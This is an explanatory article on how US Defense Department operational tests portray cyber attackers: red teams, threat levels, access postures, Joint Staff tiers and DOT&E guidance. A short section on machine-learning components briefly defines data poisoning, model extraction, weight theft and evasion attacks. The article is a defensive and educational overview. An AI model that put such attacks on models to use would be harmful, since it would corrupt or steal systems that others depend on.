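# The levels of cyber attacker portrayed in US Defense Department operational tests, and how they apply to machine learning

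## How does an adversarial assessment work, and who plays the attacker?

An adversarial assessment is a test in which a team of authorised hackers attacks a US military system while an ordinary unit uses it on a realistic mission and defends it. It is part of operational testing, which shows whether troops can do their job with a new system under field conditions. The attacking team, or red team, plays an adversary, and US testers rank adversaries on four levels: nascent, limited, moderate and advanced. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon official who approves these tests, told planners in *Cybersecurity OT&E* (2018) that an advanced cyber threat is appropriate for all systems, although readers often assume that each test picks one of the four levels.

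Operational test agencies plan and conduct the tests. The services have four independent ones: the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR) and the Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity. A fifth, the Joint Interoperability Test Command, serves the whole department. For major programmes, the Director's office approves the plans, decides whether the testing was adequate, and uses the results to judge a system's operational effectiveness (whether a unit can carry out its mission with it), suitability (whether the unit can keep it working) and survivability (whether it holds up under attack).

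Recent documents call the Department of Defense the Department of War. The new name appears in *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a February manual on the earlier, developmental stage of testing, and the change record of the *DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) lists the replacement of "Department of Defense" among its March edits. Most of the rules on red-team testing are older and use the former name. The Director's title is the same in a December 2024 department manual and an October 2025 Navy handbook.

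### Two phases

The test's present form dates from DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014), a memorandum from Michael Gilmore, then the Director, to the test agencies. Gilmore wanted them to treat cyber attack as rigorously as missiles, aircraft and electronic warfare, which they had represented in tests for decades. The memorandum covered every system under the Director's oversight that can send or receive digital data, even if only by USB stick. Any system with a two-way link to an outside network, direct or indirect, had to go through two phases of testing. Gilmore defined "system" to include the operators, the maintainers, their training and their tactics.

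The Director's office issued a new version of the procedures in April 2018. A February 2025 guidebook replaced it, according to OPTEVFOR's *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025). The handbook still builds on the same two phases.

The cooperative assessment comes first and is done openly. Testers read the system's documents, inspect the hardware, interview the people who run it, scan the network, try to crack passwords and use attack tools on the weaknesses they find. They aim to find every significant vulnerability and judge roughly how easily an attacker could exploit it. The adversarial assessment then tests what happens to the mission when a team playing the attacker uses those weaknesses against a unit that is trying to stop it.

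The red team can also use findings from the first phase in place of its own reconnaissance. A foreign intelligence service may spend months mapping a network before it does anything noticeable, but a red team has only the test window, because the unit, the vehicle or ship, and the data collectors are all booked for fixed dates. DOT&E's 2014 procedures therefore let the red team use as much of the cooperative data as it needs when it has too little opportunity to scout for itself, or when testers want to be sure the second phase covers every critical vulnerability.

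The red team can get a great deal of help. Before a Navy test, planners ask the programme for network diagrams, address schemes, firewall rules, software patch levels, lists of removable-media ports and the results of earlier tests. A real attacker would have to steal most of this information or work it out. When a red team breaks in with such help, the result is therefore good evidence that the vulnerability exists and of how much it harms the mission, but much weaker evidence of how long an attacker starting from nothing would have needed to find it.

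In its 2018 guidance, DOT&E asks agencies to hold the cooperative phase early enough for the programme to fix the problems found, but close enough to the adversarial phase that the findings still describe the system under attack.

### From intelligence to attack

Planning starts with intelligence on foreign cyber forces. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), the instruction that governs the teams, the Defense Intelligence Agency profiles these forces and passes reports on their capabilities and methods to the Director's office and the red-team chiefs. Each programme also needs a validated threat, a description of the expected attacker that defence intelligence has approved for that programme. DOT&E's 2014 procedures include a planners' checklist that covers whether the intelligence community has validated the threat and whether the red team will portray it.

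The answers go into two documents. The Test and Evaluation Master Plan sets out the strategy, schedule and funding for all of a programme's testing. The operational test plan covers a particular event, and in it the agency must name the specific threats the red team will portray, the data it will collect and the ways the test will fall short of real conditions. OPTEVFOR tells its staff to begin at least nine months before a test, and possibly more than twelve for a ship or a global network. Late paperwork has historically been the main cause of delay. Sometimes the technical details are proprietary to a contractor and the government has no right to them, which can become a limitation of the test.

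The next step is to choose a red team from a small pool. The National Security Agency (NSA) certifies each team after checking how well it can imitate an adversary and whether it can do so with minimal risk to the department's networks. US Cyber Command then accredits the team, which authorises it to operate across those networks. The earlier rules for this process are in a 2013 Joint Chiefs of Staff manual, CJCSM 6510.03, which the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction overrides wherever the two conflict. The DoD Office of Inspector General counted ten accredited teams in September 2019, though the number may have changed since. The instruction does not tie certification to any of the four threat levels, so a certified team has permission to attack and has met a standard of skill, but has not necessarily been shown to be able to do what an advanced attacker does.

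The same team may do quite different work from month to month. In an acquisition test it works with the operational test agency or the programme office, and the system's owners may know what it is doing. On live networks it can assess defences while only a few trusted insiders know what it is doing. In military exercises it plays an opposing force and tries to copy a particular foreign actor.

OPTEVFOR has had its own red team under a March 2019 directive, and brings in outside specialists when the team lacks a skill. Its handbook gives the example of expertise in MIL-STD-1553, a standard for the data links inside aircraft and weapons, which do not use internet protocols.

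Planners also decide the attacker's starting position, called the access posture. An outsider has no access to the system. A nearsider is physically close, perhaps within radio range or in the same building, but has no account. An insider has authorised access, as a soldier, administrator or maintenance contractor would. One test can use all three.

An attacker's access posture is separate from its threat level. A clerk with a valid login and no training is an insider of very low capability. A foreign intelligence service working from another continent is an outsider of very high capability, and it may become an insider by recruiting the clerk. The two settings are easy to confuse, and official documents do not always distinguish them. In its advice on master plans, OPTEVFOR has test directors state which threats they intend to portray, but the options it offers (insider, nearsider and outsider)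 describe the attacker's access and not its capability.

During the test, the red team tries to use its access to produce mission effects, meaning harm to the unit's mission, such as a false position on a commander's map or a radio that goes silent at the wrong moment. The unit carries on with its mission over a network with realistic traffic, and real defenders respond. They include local operators and administrators, and the higher-level organisations that monitor the wider network. DOT&E's 2018 guidance adds outside parties who defend any network the system connects to. If an attack would be too dangerous on the real network, the test agency can move it to a closed environment or a cyber range, which is a purpose-built practice network.

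Some steps still have to be simulated. A white card is an event that the test controllers simulate, for instance by telling the defenders that an intruder now controls a certain server. DOT&E's 2014 procedures say testers should use white cards only when necessary, and allow them when the system is too fragile or too important to risk a real exploit, or when the red team has failed to get in but the testers still want to see how the unit would react. The reason matters when reading the results, because in the first case the attack might well have worked, while in the second the red team tried and failed. In both cases, the card provides evidence about the defenders' response, but not about whether an attacker of a given level could have reached that point.

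In Navy tests, OPTEVFOR recognises four main grounds for putting a component off-limits to the red team: effects on real operations, danger to people, irrecoverable damage to the equipment, and damage to its surroundings. A shortage of spare parts is not sufficient grounds. Once the responsible authority has declared a component off-limits, nobody may scan it, touch it or act against it in any way until the test ends, and the programme must propose another way to evaluate it.

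The usual alternative is a laboratory copy, but OPTEVFOR is wary of it. The copy may lack some of the real system's vulnerabilities or have extra ones. It is also very hard to get operators to behave as they normally would when they know they are in a lab.

Data collectors keep a log throughout the assessment. For each attack, they record the starting position, the technique, its difficulty, how long it took and whether it succeeded. For the defenders, they record how long detection took, what revealed the intruder, and how long the unit took to contain the attack and restore its capabilities. They also log every white card and when it was issued. Where possible, they measure the damage using the test's existing mission measures, such as targets found or messages delivered. Otherwise, independent experts rate the effect as minor, major or severe.

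### The Tactical Ground Vehicle System

DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* example is a model plan that shows agencies how to put such an assessment in writing. It concerns a notional Tactical Ground Vehicle System, an armed reconnaissance vehicle that exchanges data by radio with other vehicles. The vehicle's internal computers and devices communicate partly over a Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, a type of wiring also used in ordinary cars. A maintenance device connects to the vehicle from outside, and some maintenance data comes from the military's unclassified network, so an attacker has several ways in besides the radio.

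The example follows the 2014 procedures, and its budget covers fiscal years 2016 to 2018. It appears to belong to a guidebook series. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) cancelled version 3.1 of that series. Because the rules have since changed, the example is best read as an illustration of method.

According to the threat paragraph, adversaries at all four capability levels (nascent, limited, moderate and advanced) will target the vehicle and try to steal or corrupt data, disrupt operations and, if they can, physically destroy equipment. For details, the plan refers to the vehicle's threat assessment and a Defense Intelligence Agency report on computer network operations.

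A directorate of the Army Research Laboratory carries out the cooperative assessment from the insider, nearsider and outsider postures while the vehicle stands in the motor pool with everything switched on. The Army's Threat Systems Management Office, an NSA-certified team, then plays the attacker from the same three postures while a unit conducts missions, first in a limited user test and again in the full initial operational test. The vehicle's crew, maintainers and administrators defend it locally, and a regional Army cyber centre supports them. If the defenders fail to notice an attack, the test agency injects a white card so that it can at least observe how they react to a detection.

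The model plan defines the threat as the full range of attackers, but its paragraph on the adversarial assessment does not assign the red team a level. It gives the three postures and otherwise requires a representative threat in line with the intelligence documents. How much of the range the test actually includes therefore depends on those documents and on the red team's abilities. The budget notes hint at an ambitious test, since they include money for the laboratory to develop advanced exploits against the vehicle, for example against the subsystems on the CAN bus.

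For safety, the red team will not knowingly launch any attack that could affect control of the vehicle while it is moving. If the risk of damage rules out attacks on the devices connected to the CAN bus, those devices go to a laboratory for separate testing, and any exploits found there enter the adversarial assessment as white cards. These precautions are sensible with a crew on board, but they mean that evidence about loss of control at speed, probably the attack a crew would fear most, has to come from laboratory work and expert judgement. The missions may also be smaller, because the vehicle normally fights alongside others like it and the plan has no resources to include them.

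### Grading the technique

There is one more scale in the procedures, and it resembles the threat levels closely enough to cause confusion. DOT&E's 2014 procedures tell testers to grade the difficulty of each technique by the training and support that an attacker would need to use it. A low grade means that someone with no formal training or material support could do it, the sort of person security specialists call a "script kiddie". Medium means that the technique takes some formal training and support, though not a high-level actor. High is for techniques that only an actor with state-of-the-art training and ample support could carry out, such as a nation state. (The wording is not consistent even within the memorandum: an attachment on test plans has novice, skilled and expert instead.)

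| Setting | What it describes | Values | When testers fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat level | The attacker's overall capability | Nascent, limited, moderate, advanced | During planning |
| Access posture | Where the attacker starts | Outsider, nearsider, insider | During planning |
| Difficulty grade (2014) | The least capable attacker who could use a given technique | Low, medium, high | After the team has tried the technique |

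A team portraying an advanced attacker can get into a system with a low-grade technique, such as using a default password that somebody left in place. This is worse for the programme than a break-in that required a custom-built exploit, because almost anyone could repeat the password break-in. If every successful technique in a report has a high grade, the system has at least withstood the simpler methods that the team tried. Gilmore asked for an assessment that would show how a system's vulnerability varies with the attacker's experience, and grading the techniques is one way to show this from a single test with a single red team.

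However, the grade rates only the technique, which may have depended on a network diagram that the red team received from the cooperative phase. Without that diagram, a novice who could run the exploit might not know where to use it.

### Machine-learning components

Some military systems now contain machine-learning components, which raise different questions for a red team. A machine-learning component, such as an image classifier that labels vehicles in a drone's video, learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by its developers. The developers collect training data, in this case many correctly labelled pictures, and run a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until the model's answers mostly match the labels. The weights are stored in a file and determine how the model responds to new pictures. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the training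 data so that the resulting model misbehaves. In model extraction, an attacker sends the model many queries and uses its answers to reconstruct it or build a working copy. In weight theft, an attacker copies the stored file. In evasion, an attacker crafts an input, such as a pattern painted on a tank's roof, that makes the unaltered model give a wrong answer.

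## What do nascent, limited, moderate and advanced mean?

The clearest public definitions of the four threat levels are in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. GAO presents the levels as the Defense Department's own terms and defines each in only a sentence or two.

### The four definitions

A nascent attacker has little or no organised ability to attack computers, and knows only what is public about the target network's underlying systems and the industry concerned. A nascent attacker targeting the reconnaissance vehicle in DOT&E's model plan might have read the manufacturer's brochure and downloaded a free scanning tool.

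A limited attacker can find networks that are easy to reach, unencrypted and built on common operating systems, and can spy on or attack them with publicly available tools. This attacker plans attacks only a little, and could realistically target a badly protected maintenance server but probably not an encrypted radio link.

A moderate attacker can use customised malware to collect intelligence widely, get into more isolated networks and sometimes cause limited effects on the networks of critical defence infrastructure. The wiring inside the vehicle is more isolated than an office network, so a serious attempt on it probably requires at least a moderate attacker.

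Advanced attackers may run complex operations over a long period, combining several sources of intelligence to reach high-value networks. They may also study the target in technical detail to do more damage. Stolen design documents, intercepted radio traffic and a recruited mechanic could all contribute to one attack on the vehicle. GAO stresses this kind of study because attackers who know more about a system have more options for attacking it.

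These definitions are hard to use to compare attackers, because they describe different things at different levels. The nascent level is mostly about organisation and knowledge, and the limited level is about tools and easy targets. Duration appears only at the advanced level. Money is not in any of the definitions, although GAO calls advanced threats "well-resourced" in the surrounding text. A group with custom malware and no patience would fit the moderate definition, but a patient group that uses only public tools is harder to place.

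The definitions also describe what an attacker is able to do, which may be more than the attacker does in a particular attack. In the 2017 attack on the credit-reporting company Equifax, the intruders exposed personal data on more than 145 million people. They got in through a known vulnerability that Equifax still had not patched in mid-May, although a fix had been available since March. An investigator could not have judged how capable the intruders were from how they got in.

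A threat level also leaves out the attacker's intent. In GAO's terminology, a threat consists of intent and capability, and the risk to a system also depends on its vulnerabilities and the consequences of an attack. A country's hackers may be advanced but have no interest in a particular programme's vehicle.

### Where the scale comes from

The scale probably comes from the Defense Intelligence Agency, but the public evidence is indirect. DOT&E's model plan does not define the four levels. It cites the agency's capstone threat assessment, whose second edition dates from May 2013. That assessment would be a natural place for the definitions, but the plan does not credit the scale to it.

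Testers used the terms before GAO published its definitions. In its annual report for fiscal 2016, DOT&E used them to grade attacks as well as attackers, as in "nascent- and limited-level attacks". This looser usage confuses the attacker's level with the difficulty of the technique.

The Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later ranked attackers in similar wording. Its *Cyber Survivability Endorsement (CSE) Implementation Guide* (2022) cites GAO's report as one of its sources for the ranking, and GAO had based its table on Defense Department information, so the similarity isn't independent confirmation.

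The labels and short definitions are public, but most of the detail is secret and held in the Defense Intelligence Threat Library, a collection of threat descriptions that intelligence specialists write and the Defense Intelligence Agency validates. Programmes can reach the library through SIPRNet, the department's network for secret information. A programme can also request a Validated Online Lifecycle Threat report, which contains links to the relevant parts of the library and answers to questions about the programme's system. If the requirements document is secret, the Joint Staff advises its writers to work with the intelligence agencies and add what specific countries can do.

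Intelligence agencies can also watch for changes in an adversary's abilities. A programme can name a "critical intelligence parameter", a threshold that would endanger the system if the adversary crossed it. A weapon's expected attacker can therefore become more capable while the weapon is still in development. Outsiders can understand what "advanced" means in general, but they usually don't know what tools or access intelligence analysts expect an advanced attacker to have against a particular weapon.

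### Breaking the levels into parts

The Department of Homeland Security has a scale that is much easier to measure against. Wells and Hoover (2016) set it out in *Introduction to Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation*, at a seminar for the department's testers. The scale's lowest level is "minimal" instead of "nascent", but the other three names are the same as the Pentagon's. It rates nine aspects of an attacker separately. In the table below, a zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw the defenders don't know about, and firmware is the software built into a device.

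| Aspect | Minimal | Limited | Moderate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General technical knowledge | Home equipment, public exploits | Business networks, zero-day exploits for less common or weaker software | Embedded systems, zero-day exploits for common, stronger software | Classified systems, zero-day exploits for restricted government and industrial control systems |
| Knowledge of the target's network | Open sources and outside scanning | Equal to an authorised user's | Equal to an administrator's | Equal to a domain administrator's |
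| Knowledge of the target's operations | Open sources and outside scanning | Specialist literature or some experience | Substantial experience | Equal to an experienced operator's |
| Hardware | Cheap home-market equipment | Tens of thousands of dollars, or dozens of hours of work | Hundreds of thousands of dollars, or hundreds of hours | Millions of dollars, or thousands of hours |
| Software | Free or inexpensive tools | Commercial software | Custom software, malware that changes its form | Custom software, malware that lives in firmware |
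| Infrastructure | Public access | Direct control of public infrastructure | Covert remote access | Covert access at close range |
| Planning | None | Short-range plans made on the fly | Operations against specific systems for specific effects | Several synchronised operations against separate targets |
| Stealth | None | Gets round common defences, hides identity | Custom tools for hiding identity | Extensive control of the defences, false-flag operations |
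| Persistence | Intermittent | Gradual and passive | Repeated active operations | Round-the-clock monitoring and control |

The values in the hardware row rise about tenfold at each step. An attacker can meet the top value with labour instead of money. One full-time engineer works roughly 2,000 hours a year, so a handful of people could put in "thousands of hours" in a few months. Organisations much smaller than a state could therefore reach the advanced level, at least for hardware.

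The same name can describe attackers of different ability on different scales. A limited attacker on the Homeland Security scale may have zero-day exploits and know the network as well as one of its users. GAO's limited attacker has publicly available tools and looks for easy targets. The same group could therefore be limited at Homeland Security and moderate at the Pentagon, so matching labels are not enough reason to apply one department's test results to the other.

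Wells and Hoover also separate an attacker's capability from their aims. They list five aims: denying a service, degrading it, manipulating data, stealing information, and using one network as a way into another. Testers can then describe, say, a moderate attacker who only wants to steal data, which they couldn't do with a single threat level.

### The Joint Staff's adversary threat tiers

The Joint Staff ranks attackers in adversary threat tiers, which help officials writing a system's requirements decide what kind of attacker the system must survive. The threat levels in an operational test instead describe the attacker that a red team portrays years later, when the system exists.

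The tiers grew out of test results. *Cyber Survivability for Future and Legacy DoD Weapon Systems* (Pitcher and Andress, 2021) recounts that the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation had reported the same "dirty dozen" vulnerabilities every year in almost every system. Older systems had only one cyber requirement, an authorisation to operate, which is an official's decision to accept a system's remaining risks and allow its use. In 2015 the deputy secretary of defense told the Joint Staff to fix this, and it created the Cyber Survivability Endorsement, a check on whether a requirements document specifies enough protection against cyber attack. By July 2022 the Joint Staff had reviewed more than 340 requirements documents for over 200 systems.

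The 2022 guide expanded the tiers to five because of a series of unclassified advisories in 2021, in which the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Justice Department described what particular countries' hackers could do. A June 2021 draft by Pitcher and Andress, who worked on the endorsement at the Joint Staff, names tiers 1 to 4 nascent, limited, moderate and advanced, and describes them in nearly GAO's words. Tier 5, "extreme", is for the best teams of the most formidable states. The draft uses the same sentence about developing detailed knowledge of the target for tiers 4 and 5, so the line between them was not very sharp. Pitcher and Andress were still discussing the tiers with intelligence officials at the time.

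The Joint Staff named some examples in its model threat statements for requirements documents. In the advanced statement, it named the GRU (Russia's military intelligence service) and the hacking groups APT-28 and APT-41, the latter of which is Chinese. In the extreme statement, it named the SVR (Russia's foreign intelligence service), the group APT-29 and the SolarWinds operation, in which attackers reached their victims through a software supplier. These are illustrations, and the Joint Staff tells programmes to check with intelligence staff about their own expected adversaries.

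The Defense Department therefore uses "advanced" in two senses. It is the top level of the four-level scale and has to include the SVR, but it is the second-highest tier of the Joint Staff's five-tier scale, where the SVR ranks above it.

### From a tier to a risk category

A tier is one of four scores that determine how much protection a system needs. The others are mission type, cyber dependency and impact. Mission type runs from 1, for services such as finance, to 5, for nuclear deterrence and other strategic missions. Cyber dependency runs from 0, for equipment with no electronics, to 5, for systems that probably won't work at all without full network support. Impact ranks how badly a compromise would hurt the mission, from 1 to 5. Together, the four scores give a cyber survivability risk category from 0 to 5.

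In the Joint Staff's sample requirements table, a system has mission type 3, threat tier 4, cyber dependency 4 and impact 3. On the 2021 draft definitions, this is a tactical weapon for the first 72 hours of a conflict, facing an advanced attacker. It can still work to some extent over a poor connection, and a compromise would cost the mission time or resources without stopping it. The simplest scoring method is the high-water mark, which takes the largest of the four numbers:

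risk category = max(3, 4, 4, 3) = 4

A category 4 system should normally have six to nine of the Joint Staff's ten cyber survivability attributes, such as controlling access, detecting anomalies and recovering after an attack. A category 1 system needs one to three, probably all of them aimed at keeping attackers out.

Taking the maximum has an odd consequence. If the expected attacker in this example dropped from tier 4 to tier 1, the category would still be 4, because cyber dependency is 4. Knowing the risk category therefore does not tell you the tier. The Joint Staff's other examples make the same point, and one of them does not follow the high-water mark at all:

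| Example | Mission type | Threat tier | Cyber dependency | Impact | Risk category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample requirements table | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Surveillance vehicle for use against drug cartels | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Strategic or national system | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Organisational support system | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The fictional surveillance vehicle patrols cities in Latin America. Its expected attackers are tier 2 drug cartels, but its risk category is 4, so its requirements document uses the standard category 4 text. That text calls for the vehicle to survive in an advanced environment and gives the GRU and APT-41 as examples. Someone who read only that text would conclude that the programme expected to face Russian or Chinese state hackers.

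The organisational support system would be category 4 by the high-water mark, since its cyber dependency is 4. The Joint Staff puts it in category 1 because the mission matters little and the expected attacker is weak. Sponsors may also score by expert consensus or by analysing each critical function separately. The guide treats understanding the risk as more important than an exact number. If the category is lower than the tier, the sponsor must state in the requirements document that it accepts the risk. This cannot happen under the high-water mark, which takes the highest score.

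Artificial intelligence raises the dependency score. In the 2021 draft, a system with AI that responds automatically is an example of dependency 5, and one with AI that doesn't is an example of dependency 4. Under the high-water mark, either system would be in category 4 or 5 even if its only expected attackers were amateurs. The score reflects how much the system relies on computing, so a high score doesn't mean that anybody has worked out what level of attacker could poison or deceive the model.

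Pitcher and Andress expected a typical modern weapon to face tier 3 and fall into category 3. DOT&E had already told planners in 2018 that an advanced threat is appropriate for all systems. A programme could therefore design a weapon to withstand a moderate attacker and then face a red team portraying an advanced one.

The endorsement that required sponsors to choose a tier was mandatory only for requirements that went through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System. In August 2025 the Pentagon's leadership ordered the department to start shutting that system down, so sponsors no longer have to choose a tier unless a new rule replaces the old one. The method may well survive, because the Joint Staff had already recommended it to programmes outside the system and the services had published their own guidance to support it.

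### Two other scales

In 2013 the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon's leaders, proposed six tiers of attacker, sorted by how they get their vulnerabilities. Attackers in the lowest two tiers exploit known flaws, those in the middle two discover new ones, and those in the top two create flaws, for instance by tampering with a product during design or manufacture. This gives a fairly clear test for placing an attacker. It also makes the supply chain central to the highest tiers, whereas GAO's definition of an advanced attacker does not mention it.

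The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes security standards for federal agencies. Its 2012 guide to risk assessment, Special Publication 800-30, instead rates an adversary's capability, intent and targeting separately, each from very low to very high. This adds the missing rating of intent, but still combines expertise, resources and opportunity in one capability score.

### Do skill, money, access and patience rise together?

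A single label works well only if an attacker who is strong in one respect is about equally strong in the others. This is a reasonable assumption for a large intelligence service, which has the money to pay skilled staff to spend months learning one target in detail. Many other attackers are stronger in some respects than in others.

The most obvious exception is an insider, such as a disgruntled domain administrator with a home laptop, free tools and no particular plan. On the Homeland Security scale, this person is advanced in knowledge of the network and minimal in hardware, software and planning. Wells and Hoover's table has no rule for combining the rows, so a tester could call the attacker advanced by taking the highest rating or minimal by taking the most common one. Part of the problem is that the table measures knowledge by comparison with account holders, which brings access posture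 back into a scale meant to measure capability.

The drug cartels in the Joint Staff's example also have uneven abilities. They employ their own developers, use hacker forums and may be well resourced, but their planning is limited and their chain of command is unclear. The Joint Staff puts them in tier 2 and describes attackers in that tier as able to discover new vulnerabilities. GAO's limited attacker has only publicly available tools, and the Defense Science Board's scale puts finding new flaws in the middle tiers. The Joint Staff's example also calls tier 2 "moderate", whereas the 2021 draft called it "limited". If the department's own writers place the same abilities at different levels, two test planners could easily do so too.

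Technical sophistication does not rise steadily either. The Joint Staff's extreme attackers break in with methods that "vary in sophistication", then use compromised accounts and badly configured systems to blend in with normal traffic. Its advanced attackers use well-known techniques, including large-scale password guessing against cloud services. These groups are distinguished more by their stealth, persistence and reach than by the difficulty of each step, so a defender who looks only for unusual exploits may miss a foreign intelligence service.

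A red team can know nearly as much as an advanced attacker but have less time to use that knowledge. Lawfare's *Summary* of the GAO report points out that the testers had classified specifications of the systems they attacked, but limited time and resources. DOT&E treats time as part of the level. It has funded long-running operations on live networks because they let red teams portray more advanced adversaries than an exercise or test of one to two weeks does. A plan that promises an "advanced" threat is therefore much easier to judge if it also states how much the red team will know about the system, what tools it will have and how many weeks it will get.

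## Which level does the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation require?

In a footnote to its February 2025 guidebook, the Director's office calls an advanced threat the appropriate level for all systems. Planners should therefore not vary the level with a system's importance, and a supply database should face the same level of attacker as a fighter aircraft. The validated threat, which specifies whose methods the red team should copy, does differ between programmes.

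But the footnote is only advice, and the department's binding manual requires something slightly different. The Director's office also took several years to settle on a single level.

### From a realistic attacker to an advanced one

Until August 2014, testers followed a "six-step" process that the Director's office had set out in memoranda. DOT&E's 2014 procedures replaced it with the two phases and set two conditions. The red team had to act consistently with the validated threat, and the assessment had to show how the system's vulnerability changed with the attacker's experience. Neither condition specifies a level, though the first suggests portraying one particular attacker and the second suggests comparing several.

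The model plan for the reconnaissance vehicle, with its four levels, dates from this period. A planner looking for a template could easily mistake the list for a set of options.

Gilmore pushed the test agencies to portray stronger attackers in a July 2016 memorandum, DOT&E's *Cybersecurity Operational Test and Evaluation Priorities and Improvements* (2016). The stated aim was still to emulate "the full range of potential threats", but many of the methods Gilmore wanted testers to develop were beyond an amateur's ability. They included custom exploits for proprietary operating systems, and attacks delivered by radio, radar or sonar. Gilmore also wanted people who had designed or operated the system to join the test team, because exploiting its key functions takes knowledge like theirs. The Director's office soon became more explicit, recommending that red teams should be able to portray adversaries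 "including advanced nation-state threats", as quoted in the trade publication FCW's *Combatant commands vulnerable to cyber attacks* (2017).

In April 2018 DOT&E issued new procedures, which drew on Gilmore's 2016 memorandum and the Joint Staff's guide to the Cyber Survivability Endorsement. Planning guidance that followed in May states that an advanced cyber threat is appropriate for all systems.

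The sentence is easy to overlook because DOT&E put it in the advice on describing the threat environment, which comes near the front of a master plan. The later advice on the adversarial assessment covers the schedule, the organisations involved, the limitations and the kinds of attack, but does not repeat the level. A programme could therefore copy the sentence into its threat section and plan a weaker attack some pages later without an obvious contradiction. The budget section is a partial safeguard, since programmes must list there any attack capabilities that their cyber teams lack and will have to develop. The guidance also had no model plan, only an "Examples" heading followed by "TBD". Anyone who wanted an example still had the older vehicle plan with its four levels, which may be one reason why people went on reading the scale as a list to choose from.

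The Department of Defense apparently cancelled both 2018 documents on 9 December 2024. Its *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), also known as DoD Manual 5000.99, cancelled the April procedures. The May guidance seems to have belonged to the guidebook series that the department cancelled the same day in its manual on master plans.

Manual 5000.99 sets rules for testing against missiles, jamming, lasers, chemical agents and nuclear effects as well as cyber attacks, so its requirement for operational tests has to make sense for all of them. Test agencies must represent the adversary's "most likely and most dangerous validated courses of action". For cyber attacks, they must use a red team that meets the department's standards.

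That wording does not mention nascent, limited, moderate or advanced attackers. It also requires two courses of action that may come from different attackers. The most dangerous one against a fighter aircraft might be a foreign intelligence service tampering with its mission software, while the most likely might be somebody stealing a maintenance contractor's password. An advanced red team can imitate both, but only if the test plan allows time for the simple attack as well as the elaborate one. The February 2025 guidebook restored the specific level two months after the manual cancelled the 2018 procedures.

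### The position in December 2026

The department had planned a single manual of cyber testing rules for everybody. Officials described it in a 2023 webinar for the Cybersecurity and Information Systems Information Analysis Center, a Pentagon information service. According to the slides (CSIAC, 2023), the developmental testers and the Director's office were to write the manual together, and it would replace the memoranda the Director had signed alone.

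Instead, the Director's office put its own rules into Manual 5000.99, and the developmental testers continued with a separate manual. CSIAC (2025) lists the second manual under the temporary number 5000.UY, and it took effect on 25 February 2026 as DoW Manual 5000.103. CSIAC (2025) also lists an accompanying guidebook with thirteen appendices, including one on assessing the cyber threat.

The Department of War's Manual 5000.103 does not set the level for operational tests. It states that developmental testing does not replace operational testing, and it makes the Director responsible for coordinating cyber test policy with the under secretary for research and engineering. Developmental testers must use representative threat tactics and current intelligence. They may also combine cooperative and adversarial work in one event, which suits a stage when engineers are still fixing the design.

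The February 2025 footnote is probably still the guidance on threat level as of December 2026. The Navy's October 2025 handbook still uses the Director's guidebook, and the 2026 manual leaves operational testing to other rules.

### How binding is the footnote?

Test agencies must follow Manual 5000.99, which is department policy. The guidebook explains how to carry out policy, and it calls a threat "appropriate" rather than ordering testers to portray it. If a programme's validated threat differs from the attacker in the guidebook, the manual's requirement for validated courses of action takes priority.

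If a payroll system's only validated threat were criminal groups with moderate abilities, a moderate red team could represent the most dangerous validated course of action and so satisfy the manual, but not the footnote. The programme would have a reasonable case for the weaker attacker, although the Director's office could reply that the intelligence was out of date. The manual calls for the latest intelligence and for threats relevant within the system's expected life, which may be decades.

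The Director can enforce the footnote mainly through other powers. For programmes on the oversight list, the Director must approve the test strategy and the operational test plan, and the agency must submit the final plan at least 30 days before the test starts. Staff in the Director's office can approve tests of individual components, but the Director must approve tests of the complete system. A programme that proposes a moderate attacker therefore has to persuade the same office that wrote the footnote. If the programme goes ahead without persuading that office, the Director can report to Congress that the test was inadequate.

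A programme can also ask for a formal exception. Manual 5000.99 lets the Director approve exceptions and procedural deviations for programmes on the oversight list. A programme would need an exception to depart from the manual itself, for example by leaving out the red team, but it probably needs only an approved test plan to depart from the footnote.

The manual also requires a "risk-based level of test" assessment, which helps decide how much testing to do and where to concentrate it, not which threat level to portray. A minor software update might need only a few days of testing because little has changed, but that doesn't justify portraying a less capable attacker.

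Some programmes have tried to avoid the tests altogether. NDIA (2021), a June presentation to the National Defense Industrial Association, lists excuses that the Director's office collected in about 2017 and 2018. One was that the programme was "just a business system". Another was that the programme could not do the testing because the request for proposals sent to contractors had not mentioned it.

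### Is an advanced attacker unfair to a brigade?

Acquisition officials have made the more serious objection that it is unfair to set a nation-state attacker against a brigade, an Army formation of a few thousand soldiers, and that doing so makes it nearly impossible for a system to earn a "survivable" rating. A secondary paper attributes this objection to Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisition chief from 2012 to 2017, but because the attribution is second-hand, it is safer to credit the argument to acquisition officials than to treat it as Kendall's own words.

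The worry about brigades had some basis in the mid-2010s, when the Army was testing its new battlefield networks. *US Army to expand cyber protection* (Gourley, 2016) reports that the operations centre in those exercises had the only cyber warrant officer (a technical specialist) assigned to any brigade-level operations centre. Other brigades had to defend themselves without one, and the Army was only beginning to try out remote help from defenders elsewhere.

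Help from outside specialists was also uneven. In its annual report for fiscal 2016, DOT&E found that some of the military's cyber protection teams had defended networks successfully in its assessments, but that many of the 68 lacked the training or equipment to give effective and timely support.

Gilmore's 2016 memorandum contains much of the reasoning behind a demanding test, though it is not a direct reply to the acquisition officials. According to the memorandum, years of testing had shown that a dedicated attacker, given enough time, can get into a network with compromised credentials. Gilmore therefore told agencies either to obtain suitable credentials for the red team in advance or to extend the test until the team could steal them. Otherwise, the red team might spend its two weeks looking for a password and leave the rest of the system untested.

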